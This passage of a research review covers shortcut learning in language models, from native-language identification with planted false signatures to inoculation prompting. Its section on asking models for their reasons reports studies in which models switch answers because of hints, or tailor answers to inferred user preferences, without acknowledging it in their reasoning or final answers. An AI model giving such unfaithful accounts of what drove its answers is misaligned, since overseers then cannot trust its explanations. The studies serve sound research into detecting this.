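Each cue either matched the author's real first language or pointed to one of the other three. In the prompt, Uluslu and colleagues told the model to disregard names, addresses, institutions, locations and cultural references. They tested Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and the larger Llama-3.3-70B, as well as Moonshot AI's Kimi-K2. The table gives macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the four languages, which would be about 25 for guessing.

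| Text added to the essay | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.3-70B | Kimi-K2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.7 | 96.5 | 93.9 |
| Supporting signature | 97.8 | 100.0 | 99.6 |
| Supporting stereotype | 84.3 | 99.8 | 99.3 |
| Misleading signature | 13.6 | 24.6 | 23.0 |
| Misleading stereotype | 50.5 | 31.0 | 20.1 |

A misleading signature lowered Llama-3.3-70B's score from 96.5 to 24.6. The model was not guessing, although guessing would have produced a similar score. It still identified the right language in roughly a quarter of the essays, whereas it would have scored 0 if it had followed the false signature every time.

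The supporting signatures serve as a control for the possibility that an odd postscript might confuse a model just because it is unfamiliar, as mask tokens can. They raised every model's score, so the drop must come from what the misleading signatures imply about the author.

The smallest model was the least affected by misleading stereotypes. Uluslu and colleagues suggest that smaller models have weaker associations between habits and nationalities. This would also explain why supporting stereotypes helped Llama-3.1-8B much less than supporting signatures did.

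The researchers repeated the experiment with 400 shorter essays from Write & Improve, an online platform for English learners. Llama-3.3-70B scored 89.9 on the unmodified essays, 18.8 with misleading signatures and 23.6 with misleading stereotypes.

These cues are much more blatant than anything in a typical exam essay. The instruction to ignore them clearly failed, but every condition included it, so the scores can't show whether it reduced the cues' effect a little or not at all.

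### Redacting names before prompting

If a model won't disregard names, one can remove them before it sees the text. Uluslu and colleagues used a named-entity recogniser to replace people, places and organisations with the word REDACTED, much as others had masked names for trained classifiers. They also tried splitting the task among several prompts, which they call agents. These are the scores of Llama-3.3-70B on the TOEFL11 essays:

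| Text added to the essay | One prompt | One prompt, names redacted | Several agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.5 | 96.4 | 73.7 |
| Supporting signature | 100.0 | 96.0 | 74.6 |
| Supporting stereotype | 99.8 | 99.9 | 74.0 |
| Misleading signature | 24.6 | 95.6 | 73.2 |
| Misleading stereotype | 31.0 | 28.3 | 73.1 |

Redaction almost completely undid the damage from misleading signatures, because a recogniser can easily find a conventional name and address, and little else in the signature hints at a country. Redaction did nothing against misleading stereotypes, because it doesn't remove words like "espresso", "siesta" and "baguette", which are not names.

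One could extend redaction to everything that hints at a culture, but this would remove much more of the text and require a reliable way to find such hints. Even redacting only names can delete useful evidence, since a misspelled place name may reflect the writer's first language.

### Splitting the task among agents

The agents are separate prompts to the same model. Uluslu and colleagues modelled them on forensic linguists, who may catalogue the features of a text before forming an opinion about its author. The procedure has four steps:

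1. A syntax agent reads the essay and lists errors in word order, agreement, tense and clause structure. For each one, it quotes a few words and briefly explains the problem.
2. A lexical agent lists misspellings and wrong words. An Italian might write *sensible* for *sensitive*, for instance, because the Italian *sensibile* means "sensitive".
3. An idiom agent lists awkward expressions and likely literal translations, such as "strong rain" for "heavy rain".
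4. A final agent receives the three lists and chooses one of the four languages.

The first three agents aren't told that the goal is to identify a language, and their prompts forbid cultural analysis. The final agent is told the goal but isn't given the essay. A false address should therefore never reach it, since an address contains no grammatical error for the earlier agents to report. However, the final prompt printed in the paper's appendix has a slot for the text, contrary to this description. The steady scores suggest that the final agent did not receive the essay, since the same model readily followed false signatures when its input included them.

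On the TOEFL11 essays, Llama-3.3-70B scored between 73.1 and 74.6 whatever the researchers added. Its scores varied more on the Write & Improve essays, with 62.2 on unmodified texts, 71.6 with supporting stereotypes and 58.3 with misleading ones. Some of the cue must have affected the predictions, perhaps because an agent quoted part of the stereotype as an awkward expression.

The idiom agent's list was the most useful. The final agent scored 70.9 with that list alone, compared with 62.8 with the syntax list and 55.5 with the lexical list. Using all three raised the score only to 73.8, so the lists probably overlap. For example, a phrase translated word for word often has unusual word order too.

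The agents' results are more stable, but they score 23 points lower than a single prompt on ordinary essays. Uluslu and colleagues argue that the lower score may be more realistic, because ordinary essays also contain cultural hints that inflate the single prompt's score. They also acknowledge that the final agent has little evidence to use when a text contains few errors. The agents list only mistakes, but a first language also influences which correct words and constructions a writer prefers. For example, the lists would not record a German writer's frequent use of subordinate clauses if all the clauses were grammatical.

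### Whether ordinary essays contain such cues

A planted cue can mislead a model even if the model's accuracy on ordinary text depends little on such cues. Suppose that five essays in a hundred mention the author's country, and that a model follows every such mention but judges the other 95 essays by their language. At most five of its correct answers come from the cue. But the same model would score very poorly if a signature naming the wrong country were added to all hundred essays.

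Redaction changed the score of Llama-3.3-70B on unmodified TOEFL11 essays only from 96.5 to 96.4, which is some evidence that names contribute almost nothing there. On the Write & Improve essays, the score rose from 89.9 to 91.3 with redaction.

Subtler cultural content is harder to rule out. Uluslu and colleagues give the example of a German learner who mentions the *Abitur*, the German school-leaving exam. A name recogniser may not detect this word, and the stereotype experiment shows that the models can use such hints.

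Suppose that 73.7, the agents' F1 score, is the most that language alone can give, and that F1 scores can be treated roughly as accuracies. For a single prompt to reach 96.5, cultural hints would then have to correct (96.5 − 73.7)/(100 − 73.7), or about 87%, of the agents' errors. That seems high for short exam essays on set questions. More likely, the agents miss much of the linguistic evidence, and the model uses at least some of it when given a single prompt.

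Other work confirms that prompted models depend on vocabulary. Uluslu and Schneider (2025), in *Investigating Linguistic Abilities of LLMs for Native Language Identification*, replaced content words and found that the accuracy of open models fell sharply, although fine-tuned models could make good use of the remaining structure. As with the tagged Parliament paragraphs, the cause of the drop is unclear, because replacing content words removes misspellings and unusual word choices as well as cultural hints.

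A model might also recognise essays from its training data and recall their labels. Zhang and Salle considered this unlikely because TOEFL11 is available to researchers but, as far as they knew, not posted publicly. As evidence against it, Uluslu and colleagues point to the high scores on Write & Improve, a corpus they say came out after the models were trained. This argument is stronger for the Llama models than for Kimi-K2, which appeared in 2025, a year after the corpus. The redaction results cannot rule out memorisation, because most of each redacted essay remains recognisable and a model that had memorised it would still score highly.

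Researchers could measure how much cultural content contributes to the score by removing it from ordinary essays by hand and leaving every error in place. If the score stayed near 96, the model would not need that content to perform well.

### Fluent writing and rewritten abstracts

Learners' essays contain many errors that a prompted model can use as linguistic evidence. Research papers contain far fewer, and many authors now use language models to polish their English. *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* examines abstracts of computational linguistics papers from three periods, written by eight groups of authors, including American and British ones. The researchers tested two open models, first with a few labelled examples in the prompt and then after fine-tuning on 1,600 other abstracts. Random guessing among the eight groups would be correct 12.5% of the time.

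| Model | Up to 2015 | 2016–2022 | 2023–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, prompted | 37.8% | 18.1% | 14.5% |
| Gemma-3-12B, prompted | 30.4% | 25.8% | 19.1% |
| Qwen3-14B, fine-tuned | 72.8% | 65.0% | 63.3% |
| Gemma-3-12B, fine-tuned | 71.8% | 62.8% | 59.0% |

The prompted models scored close to chance on the most recent papers, largely because they labelled so many authors as American. High scores on learners' essays are therefore weak evidence of how well prompting works on fluent writing, although these models are also much smaller than Llama-3.3-70B.

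Both fine-tuned models did significantly worse on papers from 2016–2022, before language models were in wide use, than on earlier ones. The further decline after 2022 was smaller and not statistically significant. The researchers link the first drop to better machine translation, but acknowledge that the topics of papers also changed between periods. They inferred authors' first languages from names and affiliations, so some labels may be wrong.

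Their rewriting experiment avoids the change in topics by having language models revise the abstracts, with instructions ranging from light proofreading to full fluency improvement. This is the reverse of planting a topical cue, because the style changes while the subject stays the same. After GPT-4o rewrote the oldest abstracts, the fine-tuned Qwen model's macro-F1 fell from 0.73 to 0.46. The classifier must have relied partly on wording, since rewriting would hardly affect one that recognised only research topics. The score of 0.46 is still well above guessing and could come from surviving traces of style or from differences in what each group studies.

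### Telling a model to ignore topic

Huang, Chen and Shu instructed a model to set content aside before Uluslu and colleagues did. Their 2024 paper, *Can Large Language Models Identify Authorship?*, compared four prompts for deciding whether two texts have the same author. The first described only the task. The second added an instruction to analyse writing style and disregard differences in topic and content. The third told the model to focus on grammatical style. The fourth repeated the instruction to disregard topic and listed features to examine, including modal verbs, punctuation, rare words, sarcasm and misspellings.

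They illustrate the difference with two film reviews by the same person. With the basic prompt, GPT-4 answered that the reviews had different authors and cited the films' different genres. When told to disregard topic, it gave the same wrong answer, and its analysis of "style" still referred to one film's scariness and the other's courtroom scenes. When told to focus on grammar, it was wrong again, citing differences in sentence length and punctuation. It reached the right answer only when given the list of features, and it then cited what the reviews have in common, such as their humour and modal verbs.

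A single example proves little, but the scores show a similar pattern. For verification, accuracy generally rose as the prompts became more specific. Huang and colleagues also asked GPT-4 Turbo to pick the author of a text from 10 or 20 candidates, given one text by each. These are the shares of correct answers (measured by micro-F1, which equals accuracy when every text gets one label):

| Prompt | Blogs, 10 authors | Blogs, 20 authors | Emails, 10 authors | Emails, 20 authors |
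|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | 36.7% | 35.0% | 73.3% | 70.0% |
| Ignore topic | 36.7% | 40.0% | 73.3% | 73.3% |
| Focus on grammar | 60.0% | 57.5% | 83.3% | 76.7% |
| Ignore topic, with list of features | 86.7% | 62.5% | 90.0% | 80.0% |

The instruction to ignore topic changed the score by at most five points, while adding the list raised it by as much as 50 points. Each test with ten authors used only about 30 texts, so one text changes the score by about three points. But an increase from 11 to 26 correct answers on the blogs is too large to be chance. The list did not help Mistral 7B, which scored 13.3% on the same blogs both with the basic prompt and with the list.

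The list clearly helps GPT-4 Turbo find useful evidence, but Huang and colleagues did not vary topic separately from author, so their results don't show whether the list also reduces the model's reliance on topic. If bloggers tend to return to the same subjects, topic points to the right author and a model loses nothing by using it. Uluslu and colleagues make this criticism, and their own results give reason for doubt, since their prompt also listed spelling, word choice and syntax as evidence and the models still followed the false signatures. *AIDBench* (2024) uses a "topic-ignored prompt" with much the same list of features to match the abstracts of research papers to their authors, a task where topic is an especially easy clue to use.

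### Asking a model for its reasons

Asking a model why it chose a label is simpler than planting false cues, but the model may invent its explanation. Zhang and Salle found that many of GPT-4's explanations were plausible, such as that a Spanish speaker wrote "related with" because Spanish uses *con*. But GPT-4 also attributed the misspelling in "my fist job" to Spanish word order, although the adjective is in its normal English position. It explained "affort" for "effort" as an Arabic speaker's confusion of *v* and *f*, but the word contains no *v*.

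A model's explanation can be wrong about the language and also about what determined its answer. Uluslu and colleagues read the models' explanations for their wrong predictions and found that they consistently failed to mention the false signature. The explanations often cited grammatical rules that don't exist or errors that the essay did not contain.

Other researchers have measured how often this happens with cues in multiple-choice questions. They ask a question with and without a hint, such as a professor's supposed opinion, and select the cases where the model switches to the hinted answer. They then check whether the model acknowledges the hint in its chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning it writes before answering. Young (2026) reviews earlier results in *Lie to Me*. Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that such hints can change answers without appearing in the reasoning.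 In 2025, Chen and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged them in 25% of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%.

Young then tested twelve open models on 498 questions with six kinds of hints. When models switched their answers, the rate at which they acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Models acknowledged a hint from a stolen answer key 79% of the time, but a claim about their own previous answer only 36% of the time. DeepSeek-R1's acknowledgement rate was 74.8%, almost twice what Chen and colleagues had found. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgement and possible changes to the model, so the percentages are hard to compare across experiments.

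The final answer a user sees may be less informative than the model's reasoning. In a rougher keyword count, Young found signs of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, 93% of the reasoning texts mentioned the hint and none of the answers did.

Multiple-choice hints state the answer, whereas a topical cue only suggests a label. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) describes a test closer to text classification, in which seven models accepted or rejected job, loan and university applications. A language model proposed concepts that might affect the decisions and produced two versions of each application, one with the concept and one without. The researchers reported a concept if it shifted decisions significantly and the model's reasoning cited it in no more than 30% of the cases where the decision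 changed.

The shift has to be lopsided to count. Suppose that adding a sentence to 1,000 applications turns 80 rejections into acceptances and 40 acceptances into rejections. A model that simply gives inconsistent answers would also produce changes, but about equally many in each direction. McNemar's test compares the two numbers:

(80 − 40)² / (80 + 40) ≈ 13.3

Chance alone would produce a value this high about three times in 10,000. The net effect is 40 acceptances, or 4 percentage points.

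Adding Spanish skills to a job application raised QwQ-32B's acceptance rate by 4 points, but the model usually didn't give this as a reason, while the other six models did. Claude Sonnet 4's loan approval rate rose by 3.7 points when a sentence said the applicant belonged to a minority religion. In one pair of applications, it called the same debt-to-income ratio a serious concern in one version and acceptable in the other, and never cited religion. These real effects are far smaller than those of a false signature, and reading the models' explanations would not reveal them.

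Similar reasoning can also accompany opposite answers. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) compares pairs of responses to the same question. The reasoning texts in pairs with different answers were 96% as similar as those in pairs with the same answer. GPT-4o was the only model whose reasoning changed significantly along with its answer.

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue that an explanation that leaves out a hint may be incomplete rather than unfaithful, because any short explanation has to omit some of what influenced the answer. They had three small models answer the same questions many times. When the hint was a professor's opinion, Gemma-3-4B mentioned it at least once in 16 attempts almost 90% of the time. More attempts made little difference when the hint was a tag in the question's metadata or a mark beside the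 suggested answer. They also found that a hint can influence the answer partly through the reasoning, even when the reasoning doesn't mention it.

This defence of the explanations is fair, but it does not make them a reliable test for shortcuts. Whether an omission is unfaithful or merely incomplete, the reader still doesn't learn about the cue. Repeated sampling might reveal some cues, though the metadata result suggests it will miss the less conspicuous ones.

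Topical cues in an essay are usually inconspicuous, and tests of newer models show that this matters. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested 15 open models, including DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6. They gave each model a question on which people disagree, along with evidence of the user's views. The evidence was either a summary that stated those views or raw material, such as emails or browsing history, from which the model had to infer them.

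In their reasoning, all 15 models were less likely to record a decision to tailor their answer when they had to infer the preference from raw material. When asked which side the material pointed to, each of the 11 models tested was right more than 80% of the time. Even when the two kinds of evidence were equally clear, the models recorded the decision about 13 to 14 percentage points less often for the raw material.

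Gema and colleagues also told the models to attribute every relevant piece of information to its source and explain how it shaped the answer. In 26 of 30 comparisons, the models were still significantly more likely to follow a preference without recording that they had done so when it was implied than when it was stated.

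## Which feature a model follows when topic and the intended signal agree

A false signature shows what a model does when topic and language point to different labels. In training data they more often point to the same label, as they can in a prompt's labelled examples. Such examples may not show which feature matters, but the model still has to settle on a rule. Researchers can identify that rule by testing the model on texts where the two features point to different labels.

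### The two-by-two design

*Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* illustrates the design with reviews. The model sees positive reviews of films with the label 1 and negative reviews of restaurants with the label 0. From these examples alone, 1 could mean "positive" or "about a film". Two features with two values each make four kinds of review, and the examples cover only two of them:

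| | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|
| Film | In the examples, label 1 | Only in the test |
| Restaurant | Only in the test | In the examples, label 0 |

The test reviews show whether a model classifies by sentiment or by topic. The model will label a positive restaurant review 1 if it uses sentiment and 0 if it uses topic.

In the examples, sentiment and topic give every text the same label. In the test, they give every text different labels, so with only two labels available, each answer matches exactly one of the two rules. For example, a test might have 100 positive restaurant reviews, which sentiment labels 1 and topic labels 0, and 100 negative film reviews, which sentiment labels 0 and topic labels 1. If the model labels 90 of the restaurant reviews 1 and 80 of the film reviews 0, it has followed sentiment in 170 of 200 cases, or 85%, and topic in the other 15%.

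A score of 50% is harder to interpret. A model with no preference would get it, but so would a model that guesses or one that answers 1 every time.

Both rules fit the examples perfectly, so the rule the model follows reflects a bias that the model already had or that the training method produces.

### Topic against sentiment in a prompt

The researchers ran this test in January 2023 on two versions of OpenAI's GPT-3. One, davinci, had only general pretraining. OpenAI had also trained the other, text-davinci-002, to follow instructions. Each prompt contained 16 examples, eight labeled 0 and eight labeled 1. For topic, the test contrasted IMDb film reviews with Yelp reviews of restaurants and services.

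On 1,200 test reviews with topic as the competing feature, text-davinci-002 followed sentiment 92.4% of the time and davinci only 56.1%. When the competing feature was review length, davinci followed sentiment 98.4% of the time, so topic evidently interfered with davinci's use of sentiment much more than length did.

The result changed when the intended feature was harder to recognise. In another test, the label could depend on whether one sentence entails another or on the genre of the text, such as government documents or fiction. Davinci followed genre 88.5% of the time and text-davinci-002 34.1%. Government documents and fiction differ in topic as well as genre. Translationese is probably more like entailment than sentiment, because a few obvious words aren't enough to identify it.

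The researchers then tried four ways of telling the models which feature they meant. The table shows how often each model followed that feature:

| Change to the prompt | Topic over sentiment, davinci | Topic over sentiment, text-davinci-002 | Entailment over genre, davinci | Entailment over genre, text-davinci-002 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.9% | 7.6% | 11.5% | 65.9% |
| Instruction naming the feature | 22.4% | 98.9% | 13.5% | 86.1% |
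| Descriptive labels, such as "movie" | 99.0% | 99.5% | 28.5% | 74.9% |
| A fixed explanation after each example | 74.2% | 73.6% | 20.9% | 75.9% |
| Half the examples replaced with ones where the features disagree | 99.7% | 99.3% | 53.4% | 79.2% |

An instruction alone made text-davinci-002 switch almost completely from sentiment to topic, but it made davinci follow topic less often than before. It was harder to get a model to ignore an easy feature in favour of a hard one. Even when eight of the 16 examples contradicted genre, davinci followed entailment only 53.4% of the time, which is close to chance.

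### Planted words and sentences in the examples

Tang, Kong and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners*, used a feature unrelated to the task. They put four labelled reviews in a prompt and added the same word or sentence, such as "This is a shortcut", to the end of the reviews with one label. They then added it to test reviews with the opposite label. A model that ignored the addition would lose no accuracy.

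These are their results for OPT, a family of open models from Meta:

| Model | Normal accuracy, SST2 film reviews | Points lost with a planted word | Points lost with a planted sentence | Points lost with a planted sentence, product reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 90.1% | 5.8 | 21.8 | 49.8 |
| OPT-2.7B | 86.1% | 0.8 | 27.4 | 58.6 |
| OPT-6.7B | 93.5% | 8.5 | 23.6 | 49.2 |
| OPT-13B | 96.0% | 20.6 | 33.7 | 34.6 |

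The additions did little harm by themselves. When they appeared in the prompt but not in the test reviews, the OPT models' accuracy changed by less than five points. The large losses must therefore come from the association between the addition and the label.

Tang and colleagues conclude that larger models rely more on such shortcuts. The results on film reviews fit that conclusion, but on product reviews the planted sentence reduced the largest OPT model's performance the least. When models had to extract a director's name from a sentence, performance also dropped less for OPT-13B than for OPT-1.3B.

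With eight examples in the prompt, a planted sentence in one example lowered accuracy more than the same sentence in four. Additions at random positions had the smallest effect. Writing style also affected the models' predictions when all the examples with one label were in biblical or Shakespearean English. The tests did not include topic, which, unlike a planted sentence, is spread through the text.

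### Concepts tied to a label

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Explore Spurious Correlations at the Concept Level in Language Models*, studied associations between a label and a whole subject, such as food. The subject can appear in words the model never saw during training. If most training reviews that mention burgers or salsa are positive, a classifier may also classify a complaint about an overdressed Thai steak as positive.

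Their measure compares accuracy on texts that mention the concept with accuracy on texts that do not, separately for each label:

bias = (accuracy on positive texts with the concept − accuracy on positive texts without it) − (accuracy on negative texts with the concept − accuracy on negative texts without it)

Suppose a classifier correctly labels 96% of positive reviews that mention food and 92% of other positive reviews, but only 90% of negative reviews that mention food and 95% of other negative reviews. Its bias is (96 − 92) − (90 − 95) = 9 points. Much of this bias would not show up in overall accuracy, because the gain on positive reviews offsets most of the loss on negative ones. For data with five ratings, the researchers average the same difference over all pairs of ratings.

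They fine-tuned DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, on each original data set and on a biased version without any negative texts that mention the concept. They also gave GPT-3.5 prompts with eight examples. In the biased prompts, the four examples with the concept had one label and the four without it had the other, as in the two-by-two design. These are the bias scores for concepts tied to positive labels:

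| Concept and data | DistilBERT, original data | DistilBERT, biased data | GPT-3.5, balanced prompt | GPT-3.5, biased prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food, restaurant reviews (CeBaB) | −0.7 | 14.9 | 0.7 | 3.2 |
| Food, Yelp | 3.4 | 3.9 | 3.0 | 1.7 |
| Ambiance, restaurant reviews (CeBaB) | −0.9 | 7.0 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| Colour, Amazon shoe reviews | 1.4 | 15.0 | 9.5 | 11.0 |

Fine-tuning on biased data could have a large effect. DistilBERT's accuracy on CeBaB reviews that mention food fell from 74.1% to 58.1%. Biased prompts had much smaller effects, and the bias for food on Yelp even went down. Zhou and colleagues suggest this is because a few examples can't create a strong association. Another likely reason is that their GPT-3.5 prompts called the answer a "sentiment label", which identified sentiment as the feature to use. The GPT-3 prompts with labels 0 and 1 didn't indicate which feature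 to use.

Three methods reduced the bias in the fine-tuned models for eight concepts where it was above 1. The average size of the bias was initially 4.9 points. Masking the ten words most associated with each concept lowered it only to about 4.4, so the shortcut cannot depend on just those words. Discarding texts until the labels were balanced lowered it to 3.4. Adding new texts worked best, lowering it to 2.7 without lowering average accuracy on texts that mention the concept. ChatGPT created these by inserting the concept into existing texts with the underrepresented label, for example by adding a remark about limited food options to a negative review of a zoo.

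### Larger models are not always safer

Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Shortcut Maze*, built a benchmark to test whether larger models resist subtler shortcuts. They fine-tuned BERT and three of Meta's Llama models on texts with seven types of shortcut, including two that involve places or subject matter:

- They added a sentence to each review saying that the author wrote it in a certain country or city. In the Yelp data, one-star reviews always named a city and five-star reviews always named a country, with a mix in between. The test reviews named places that did not occur in training.
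- They took reviews of how a beer feels in the mouth and added a passage about either its aroma or its appearance. The higher the rating, the more likely the passage was to be about aroma.

The patterns include a single planted word, rewriting in the style of Shakespeare or Hemingway, and added aroma reviews whose ratings matched the label. The table shows how many points of macro-F1 each model lost between a test with these patterns intact and one with them reversed.

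| Shortcut and data | BERT | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country or city, Yelp reviews | 33.4 | 4.3 | 6.9 | 1.9 |
| Country or city, texts labelled by emotion | 42.7 | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| Aroma or appearance, beer reviews | 12.8 | 1.0 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| Opinion of the aroma, beer reviews | 21.1 | 2.5 | 8.9 | 22.6 |
| The word *honestly*, Yelp reviews | 31.0 | 4.2 | 56.2 | 9.9 |
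| Author's style, texts labelled by emotion | 45.1 | 31.3 | 34.0 | 36.7 |

The Llama models usually lost less performance than BERT, but Llama 2 13B often lost more than Llama 2 7B. The 13B model's 56-point loss is not statistically significant, so unstable training may partly explain it. The researchers conclude that a larger model is not necessarily more robust.

The shortcuts based on place and subject had little effect on the Llama models. This is encouraging, but these models can judge ratings and emotions directly from the text, so a shortcut adds little. The intended signal is much less useful to a classifier that has to recognise translations.

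### When sentence structure stands for a subject

Using grammatical features keeps topic out of a classifier only if sentence structure carries no information about topic. Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) found in *Learning the Wrong Lessons* that language models can learn to associate sentence structure with topic.

They fine-tuned OLMo 2, an open model, on 21,606 facts such as that Paris is in France. Every type of fact had its own sentence pattern, a fixed sequence of parts of speech. Facts about countries used one pattern, for example, and facts about genres another. The wording said only that two things are related, so the pattern itself was a clue to the type of fact. The researchers then asked the models to complete facts in their usual pattern and in a pattern from another subject. These are the shares of correct answers for the 13-billion-parameter model:

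| Wording in the test | Usual pattern | Pattern from another subject |
|---|---|---|
| Same as in training | 94% | 40% |
| Synonyms | 93% | 42% |
| Words with the opposite meaning | 93% | 56% |
| Random words with the same parts of speech | 13% | 24% |
| Paraphrase with a different structure | 84% | 50% |

The model often failed to complete a fact it knew when the sentence came from another subject. It also gave the same answer when the wording reversed the meaning. But it was almost always wrong when random words filled the usual pattern. The association must therefore depend partly on familiar wording, and the experiment doesn't show that the sequence of parts of speech is enough to produce it. The models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters behaved similarly.

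Shaib and colleagues also looked for this effect in existing models, using instructions for judging the sentiment of tweets. When the instructions were reworded, OLMo 2 7B was correct 85% of the time with those from its "own" domain and 48% of the time with the others. However, they counted an instruction as part of the model's own domain if the model had answered correctly with the original wording. Instructions that failed once are likely to fail again after a small change, so some of this gap would appear in any model.

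The controlled experiment is a reason to check whether the grammatical features used in translation classifiers carry topic information. For example, parliamentary speeches on budgets may contain more numerals and lists than speeches on human rights. If so, a classifier given only part-of-speech tags could still learn about the topic. Predicting the topic from the tags would show how much topic information they contain.

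### One number for each feature

Most of these experiments compare a handful of features, but one from 2026 used the two-by-two design for 37, including language, hedging, passive voice and lying. Its main model was Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model from Alibaba. In one test, the model learned to separate Spanish code from English prose. When it was then given Spanish prose and English code, it sorted them by language rather than by whether the text was code.

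The 37 features gave 663 usable pairs. The researchers trained on each pair in both directions (for example, Spanish code against English prose, then English code against Spanish prose), for a total of 1,326 contests. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the passages, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked that each had the right features. They compared fine-tuning with linear probes on Qwen's activations.

They measured each contest in log-odds, the natural logarithm of how many times more probable the model considers one label than the other. A value of 3, for instance, means about 20 times as probable. The margin of feature A over feature B is the average log-odds in favour of A's label on the two kinds of text left out of training. The researchers found that they could give every feature a single number s, its strength, such that

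margin of A over B ≈ s(A) − s(B)

Like chess ratings, the features' strengths can be used to predict which of two features will win and by how much. If three features have strengths of 12, 5 and 2, the first should beat the second by 7 and the third by 10, and the second should beat the third by 3. To test this, the researchers calculated the strengths from all pairs but one and predicted the result for the missing pair. They predicted the winner correctly for 92.4% of pairs with fine-tuning and 96.5% with probes.

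Language and leetspeak (digits in place of letters) were among the strongest features, and lying and sycophancy were among the weakest. The strong features are visible in almost every word, but a reader has to understand the text to notice the weak ones. No feature covered translation or an author's first language, but both signals are faint and would probably rank low.

Topic played no part in most contests between features, because both classes drew on the same pool of subjects, such as how diet affects mood. The exception was "medical topic", which contrasted medical texts with ordinary ones. The researchers paired similar subjects, matching a passage about reopening a blocked artery with one about a blocked drain. This put subject matter in the same ranking as the other features. But it is only one contrast, and medical vocabulary runs through a whole passage. Translations and originals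 from the same parliament differ much less, often only in a few names.

How widely a cue is spread matters more for some classifiers than for others, and for probes simple algebra shows why. Suppose feature A shifts a text's average activation by +a or −a from some midpoint, and feature B shifts it by +b or −b, where a and b are lists of numbers. The two training classes are then centred at a + b and −a − b. A simple probe scores texts along the line between these centres, so its direction is a + b. A test text with A's positive value and B's negative value lies at a − b, and its score is

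(a + b) · (a − b) = |a|² − |b|²

The probe therefore follows whichever feature shifts the average activation more. A single place name changes few of the activations in a long paragraph, so it should have little influence on such a probe. Fine-tuned models, however, responded to single inserted words and marks much more strongly than the shift in activations would suggest. A fine-tuned translation classifier might therefore rely on *Bilbao* even if a probe on the same model did not.

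A single strength score for each feature does not always predict which one a model will follow. For some pairs, it depended on how the features' values were combined in training. The fine-tuned model followed mood after training on confident, happy texts against hedged, sad ones, but followed confidence after training on confident, sad texts against hedged, happy ones. When two features were similarly strong, the model used neither in about 40% of fine-tuning runs and gave nearly every text the same label. The strengths measured by fine-tuning and by probing also agreed less well with six features than with two, which matters because real texts differ in far more than two ways.

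The researchers also added texts in which the features disagreed, and labelled them according to the weaker feature. The number of these counterexamples mattered more than their share of the training data. When the researchers added a full set of one missing kind of text, the model learned to classify the other missing kind correctly for 69% of feature pairs. It usually failed when the two features differed in strength by more than about 12.7.

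The researchers designed the experiments, but an AI system carried out most of them and nobody reviewed the code in detail. They consider the project slightly less rigorous than an interim report from a research training programme. They think it more likely than not that at least one conclusion is wrong, but that the overall story has about an 80% chance of being correct. They are most concerned about the generated passages, which they only spot-checked.

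### Naming the intended feature

The same experiment tested whether an instruction during training can help the model follow the weaker feature. One version told the model to classify passages by how many specific figures they contain and to ignore everything else. The comparison was a neutral prompt of the same form.

With fine-tuning, naming a feature in the instruction shifted the model towards it in the large majority of cases, including for most features the model had not been following. Such a shift is not always large enough to change which feature the model follows, though, and the model relied less on some of the strongest features when they were named. The instruction barely changed the probe's results, even though the model read it before the passage. The researchers infer that the instruction changes the model's answer without much changing how the model represents the passage.

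This result is compatible with the native language experiments, in which models followed false signatures despite an instruction to disregard names and addresses. Those models received the instruction only when classifying, and the false signature contradicted the rest of the essay. In the fine-tuning experiment, the model received the instruction while it was still learning which rule to use, and since both rules fitted every training text, the instruction only had to break the tie between them.

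For the translation task, the equivalent would be to fine-tune a language model with a prompt that asks whether the German is a translation and tells it to ignore the topic and any names. Nobody in these studies tried this. A probe on the same model would need a different fix.

### Inoculation prompting

In a related technique called inoculation prompting, researchers instead name the unwanted feature. They train the model on texts with an added instruction to produce the unwanted behaviour, then remove the instruction before using the model. Two groups published the idea in October 2025.

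Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers to maths questions that were all in Spanish and all in capital letters. Without any instruction, the model learned both habits. When they told the model in the training prompts that it always speaks Spanish, it later answered in English but often still used capitals. When they told it instead that it always capitalises its answers, it learned Spanish without the capitals. They propose that the instruction makes the habit less surprising, so training changes the model's general behaviour less. These models wrote text rather than classifying it, but their training data, like that in the two-by-two design, had two features that always occurred together.

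In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested the technique on a classification task with a topical shortcut. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on restaurant reviews rated from 0 to 4. In the training data, reviews that mentioned ambiance were always rated 3 or 4, and all others were rated 0 to 2. Each review also had tags such as "ambiance" or "food", which made the shortcut easier to find. In the test data, reviews that mentioned ambiance had the lower ratings.

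During training, the inoculation prompt described the shortcut, for example by saying that reviews in the ambiance category have higher ratings than others. When tested without this sentence, the model did much better than one trained with a neutral prompt, and the best of six such prompts recovered most of the accuracy lost to the biased training data. Precise descriptions of the shortcut worked better than vague ones. Prompts that tied high ratings to food or shoe size did much worse, so the benefit does not come just from adding a sentence in training. Instructing the model at test time to disregard the category made only a small difference by itself.

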